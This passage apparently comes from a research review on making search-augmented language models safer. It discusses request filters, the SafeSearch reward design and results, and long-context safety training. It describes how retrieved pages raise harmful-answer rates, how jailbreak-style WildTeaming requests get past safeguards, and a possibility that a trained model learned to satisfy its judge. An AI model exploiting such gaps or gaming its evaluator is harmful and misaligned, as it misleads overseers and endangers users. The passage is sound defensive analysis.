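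A company could therefore get good results by checking only the request, before it retrieves anything. If the 2.9% of harmful requests that the filter missed drew harmful answers as often as the rest, the share of all harmful requests that get a harmful answer with a fetched page would fall from about 47% to 1.4%. However, the requests in this test were openly harmful, and trivia questions are a very easy test for false alarms. A filter that reads only the request also can't help when a harmless request leads the model to a page full of dangerous detail.

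When the researchers replaced the harmful request with a neutral one to summarise the page, the filter stopped only 35.0% of the pairs. They treat this as a gap in the defence, but some of the pages were safety advice, which is harmless to summarise. Nobody can say how many of the remaining pairs the filter should have stopped unless they check what the models would have written.

### Training search agents

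Zhan and colleagues trained the model itself. The EACL 2026 version of *SafeSearch* reports these results for Qwen2.5-7B. RRB and StrongREJECT contain mostly plain harmful requests, while WildTeaming contains requests written to get past safeguards. The last column shows accuracy on harmless trivia questions.

| System | Harmful, RRB | Harmful, StrongREJECT | Harmful, WildTeaming | Trivia correct |
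|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 16.2% | 14.3% | 81.7% | 39.2% |
| Passages always added | 44.3% | 51.0% | 87.3% | 48.8% |
| Search agent, before training | 29.1% | 27.3% | 83.9% | 45.5% |
| Agent trained for accuracy only | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% | 54.9% |
| The same agent, unsafe searches blocked | 30.5% | 31.1% | 84.7% | 54.6% |
| The same agent, unsafe documents removed | 31.7% | 35.2% | 85.7% | 55.1% |
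| SafeSearch | 6.7% | 3.3% | 15.6% | 54.9% |

Removing unsafe documents lowered harm by only about 1 point, which fits An and colleagues' finding that most unsafe answers came from safe document sets. SafeSearch cut the accuracy-trained agent's rates by 79%, 91% and 82%, leaving all three well below those of the original model without search, with no loss of accuracy on trivia. A 3-billion-parameter model also fell below its no-search rates.

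The training combined 79,168 ordinary questions with 12,204 safety prompts. A correct answer to an ordinary question earned a reward. For the safety prompts, a safe answer earned between 1 and 4 points depending on how helpful it was, and an unsafe one cost 1.5. Each search query added a small amount:

0.01 × 0.9^(*t* − 1) × (+1 if safe, −3.5 if unsafe)

where *t* is the query's place in the sequence. An unsafe first query therefore cost only 0.035 points. Even so, when Zhan and colleagues left out the query reward, the harmful rate on StrongREJECT was 9.5% instead of 3.3%. Software that simply blocked unsafe searches helped much less, perhaps because it left the model's own tendency to comply intact.

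SafeSearch may have restored the no-search rate partly by searching less. On RRB, the accuracy-trained agent searched for 72.8% of requests and the SafeSearch agent for 21.8%. On StrongREJECT, the share fell from 68.6% to 4.9%. Declining to search for help with a crime is sensible, but these results don't show how the trained model would respond if a company's software always added documents. The trained model also needs its own baseline, because it might refuse more even without search. Testing it with no documents and with documents always added would provide that baseline and show how the documents change its responses.

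The version trained without rewards for helpfulness or safe queries had the lowest harm rates. It gave harmful answers to 5.9% of the WildTeaming requests, but its safe answers averaged 1.81 out of 4 for helpfulness, compared with 2.60 for SafeSearch. A developer who looked only at harm would have chosen a much less helpful model.

Two other features of the study could make the results look better than they are. The same model, GPT-OSS-20B, judged answers during training and in the final test, so SafeSearch may have learned to satisfy that judge. The safety prompts also came from the training portion of WildTeaming, although the other two test sets had different sources. All the searches used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The training ran on eight high-end graphics processors, which makes it impractical for a company that uses a closed model through an online service.

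### Training on long texts

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) had earlier tried to teach safety in long contexts directly. Their training set is also called *LongSafety* but is unrelated to Lu and colleagues' benchmark. It has about 17,000 examples, averaging 40,900 tokens, each with a safe response. Some examples pair a misleading or harmful question with harmless text, and others contain text that is partly or wholly harmful.

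Their most useful comparison tested whether the long texts were necessary. They combined ordinary long-document training with a short version of the safety data, which had the same questions and responses but no long text. This improved safety in long contexts less than the full version did, so it was not enough to teach a model to refuse short requests and separately teach it to read long documents. The result supports the idea that safety training should include the kind of input the model will receive in use.

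The full version improved the safety scores of models with up to 8 billion parameters without reducing their general abilities. But the long-context safety test was multiple choice, so it measured whether a model preferred a safe response to three alternatives, not what the model would have written. Half of the test's ten tasks also appeared in the training data. The test did not compare the same requests with and without the long text, so it can't show whether training removed the effect of the text or made the models safer in general.
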